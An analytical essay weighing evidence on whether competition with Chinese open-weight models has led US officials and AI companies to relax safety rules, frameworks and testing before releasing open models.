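If competition with China lowers the bar for releasing open models, we would expect officials to cite China when they relax rules, and companies to loosen their safety frameworks in response to Chinese releases. We would also expect developers to give China as a reason for publishing, and to spend less time on testing as Chinese models improve. The claim would be doubtful if American companies tested just as lightly before Chinese models were good, or if they would have published the same models anyway. Nobody can observe a world without Chinese open models, so all the evidence is indirect.

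### What officials have said

President Trump made the most direct statement on May 21, 2026, when he said he had cancelled the signing of his AI order because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The newsletter essay *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) says the draft reportedly had the government vet the national-security risks of frontier models, and that the order he signed in June contains no such language. But Lennett found the two versions nearly identical, so it is less clear how much the president's motive changed the order.

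David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and still advises it, made a similar argument after Kimi K3 came out. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* quotes him as saying that the "light-touch regulatory approach is working" and that America will keep winning if it avoids unnecessary rules. Tech Brew reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told an interviewer that the administration wanted to build American open source and make it the world's preferred choice. But he has also given a reason unrelated to China. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) reports him telling a security conference that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed.

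None of these statements explains why the August framework exempted open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Axios a different explanation, that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of American companies with closed models more than it fears Chinese competition.

Officials have also overridden the argument that competition with China requires speed. When CAISI widened its testing agreements in May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a sharp change from an approach that put speed first to beat China. In June, the government held back models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks objected that this departed from the president's strategy for winning the race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

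All the models held back in June were closed. Officials have been more lenient with open models, where Chinese competition is strongest. This is consistent with the claim that competition with China lowers the bar, but also with officials thinking American open models were too weak to worry about.

### The July talk of restricting Chinese models

Some officials wanted to act against the Chinese models themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that the administration considered in 2025:

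- putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist;
- issuing a security advisory about them;
- making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches;
- using supply-chain rules against the models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026, and cabinet members discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. They backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government still had not blacklisted any of these developers over distillation by mid-October.

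In November, Reuters reported a milder plan, under which American companies would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The rule would cover Airbnb, because its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)).

The episode suggests that officials worry more about who makes a powerful open model than about anyone being able to download it. Their public complaints were mostly about theft. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions over covert, large-scale distillation, while the White House defends open models in general. Fortune reported that the proposed ban was also meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack, though attackers could have kept their copies. If officials had thought a model as capable as Kimi K3 was too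 dangerous for anyone to publish, they would presumably have wanted to review American equivalents too. They may reasonably have thought the danger was still tolerable, because CAISI and UK AISI had just found Kimi K3 well below the frontier in hacking.

### What company frameworks say about rivals

The best documentary evidence is in the companies' own safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 and found that at least six appeared to let a company consider rivals' models when deciding how much protection its own model needs.

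| Company and version | What the framework said |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might protect weights less if public models with weaker security were about as capable, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. |
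| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the attack would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including current open-weight models. |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks refer to publicly available models, and the strongest of those are now mostly Chinese. A Chinese release can therefore loosen these companies' requirements, even though none of the passages that Williams and colleagues quote mentions China.

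Five of the six companies introduced this idea between February and April 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 startled the American industry. Companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, which is a more ordinary explanation for most of these dates than a reaction to R1. Anthropic had added its broad version in October 2024, before R1 existed.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, make sure it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI didn't need this provision for gpt-oss, which it had rated below High.

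The last condition would mean little for open weights, because an attacker can remove the extra refusals that make a model look more protective than its rival. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, and the rewrite would be a good opportunity to say whether the provision applies to published weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause development of a model it judged dangerous if a competitor already had a comparable one. It cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse the change. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a wider pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model, and gives OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as an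 example.

These cases are good evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, but poor evidence about the effect of China, since both companies' closest rivals are American. They are also of little use for judging open-weight models, because the models involved are closed.

### What developers say about China

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in August 2025 that without gpt-oss the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this was a factor in the decision to release it, though not the only one.

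His statement supports half of the claim. If Chinese competition led OpenAI to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private, the competition added whatever risk came with that model. But gpt-oss had the most thorough worst-case test any developer has reported for an open-weight release, so competition doesn't seem to have made OpenAI careless.

Other developers have been less explicit about competition with China. Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, which shows that it saw nationality as a selling point. NVIDIA and Thinking Machines mainly give other reasons. Companies have an incentive to mention China when they want favorable treatment from the US government, so even a clear statement would be only moderate evidence of why they released a model's weights.

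### The time between training and release

A shortening gap between the end of training and the publication of weights would be useful evidence, because companies can't easily disguise it. Nobody seems to have collected the figures for open models. Developers announce release dates but rarely say when training finished, and the end point can be unclear when a model goes through several rounds of later training.

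There are only hints that competition with China lowers safety standards. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests of its closed models from months to days. OpenAI disputed that this meant lower standards. In its framework update the same month, OpenAI said that automated tests would help it keep up with a "faster cadence" of releases, so shorter testing times could also mean more efficient testing. OpenAI also put a limit of 14 business days on reviewers' changes to its gpt-oss study, which suggests a deadline but doesn't show whose competition led to it.

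A proper study would compare models of similar capability from before and after January 2025, and compare each company's open models with its closed ones. If Chinese competition were the cause, the gap should have shrunk more for the open models.

### Evidence against the claim

OpenAI twice postponed its open model in the summer of 2025. Altman announced the second delay on July 11, a few days before the planned release, saying the company needed time for more safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once they were out. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 that same week. A company that put beating Chinese rivals first would have been tempted to publish at once, but OpenAI waited until August 5. Outsiders can't be sure that safety was the whole reason for the delay, since a strong new competitor also gives a company a reason to improve its model. Even so, this is the clearest case of an American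 developer delaying a release despite pressure from Chinese competition.

The leading laboratories also refuse to open their strongest models. Manhattan Institute says they don't even open their older ones, partly because they fear distillation. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) contrasts American companies that keep trailing models closed with Chinese ones that apparently share their best. If Chinese competition strongly pushed companies to publish their models, these companies should have done so by now. Their refusal is weak evidence about their safety standards, though, because they earn their money by selling access.

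American companies would have commercial reasons to release open-weight models even without competition from China. NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run their own models, and a young company can win customers and attention by giving a good model away. Meta was publishing Llama models in 2023, well before Chinese open models took the lead.

Those early releases also count against the claim because the Llama 3 and Gemma teams were already reporting little more than refusal rates before DeepSeek released R1. Thin testing of American open models therefore began before the competition that is supposed to have caused it.

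### Whether American leadership raises standards

Hedlin makes nearly the opposite claim. He thinks American developers could invent safeguards that are hard for users to remove, and could spread them by building them into the models they release. He thinks the United States could also share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also argues that a government with no frontier open models of its own would have little credibility in proposing limits on them, because China would suspect a pretext for holding back its industry.

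Developments since the release of gpt-oss give this some support. Thinking Machines has adopted part of OpenAI's method, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes near-frontier weights, has endorsed worst-case fine-tuning, though it is impossible to say how much OpenAI's example influenced Z.AI's position.

Developers' practices have changed much less than the documents. Developers reported no comparable test for the Chinese models that came out soon after gpt-oss, or for Muse Spark Open when it was released. An example can raise standards only if the leader keeps setting it and others have a reason to follow.

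An agreement with China may also depend more on China's own fears than on American models. Webster points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently didn't regard GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could change that. In his July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control. American open models might make negotiations more equal, as Hedlin says. But they would also give American companies, which lobby effectively, more to lose from a strict agreement.

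### A lower bar or a higher baseline

Releases could become riskier over time in two ways. A developer could lower its bar by accepting more danger or weaker evidence than it used to. Or it could keep the same limit on added risk while the public models it compares itself with get better.

Suppose a company won't publish a model that scores more than 3 points above a leading public model on SecureBio's virology test. In 2025, it would have withheld a model that scored 50%, because gpt-oss scored 40.7%. In 2026, the same rule would let the company publish that model, because Kimi K3 scored 48%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes such marginal assessments from standards fixed at a point in time, under which the result would be the same in both years.

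There is strong evidence that the baseline is moving. Companies wrote the comparison into their frameworks, Meta and Thinking Machines used it to defend releases in 2026, and the scores of public models have clearly risen. Chinese developers account for much of that rise, though American open models contributed. Some Chinese models may also have gained part of their ability through distillation from American ones.

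A moving baseline may still be harmful even if the dangerous capability is already public. Williams and colleagues argue that when a company matches a less careful rival, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

The case that competition lowers the bar is weaker, and it differs between officials and developers. Officials have openly cited the lead over China as a reason for light rules, so competition has probably made them more permissive towards open models. It's less clear that stricter rules would have changed any particular release so far.

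Among developers' releases, Muse Spark Open is the most suspicious case. Meta published it three months after Kimi K3 and left the full evaluation report for later, and American safety documents had already become thinner since gpt-oss. But Meta had long favoured open models, and no public evidence shows that it would have tested more, or waited, if Kimi K3 hadn't existed. A dated record, written before testing began, of the company's limit and the public models it planned to compare against would let an outsider see which of the two had changed.
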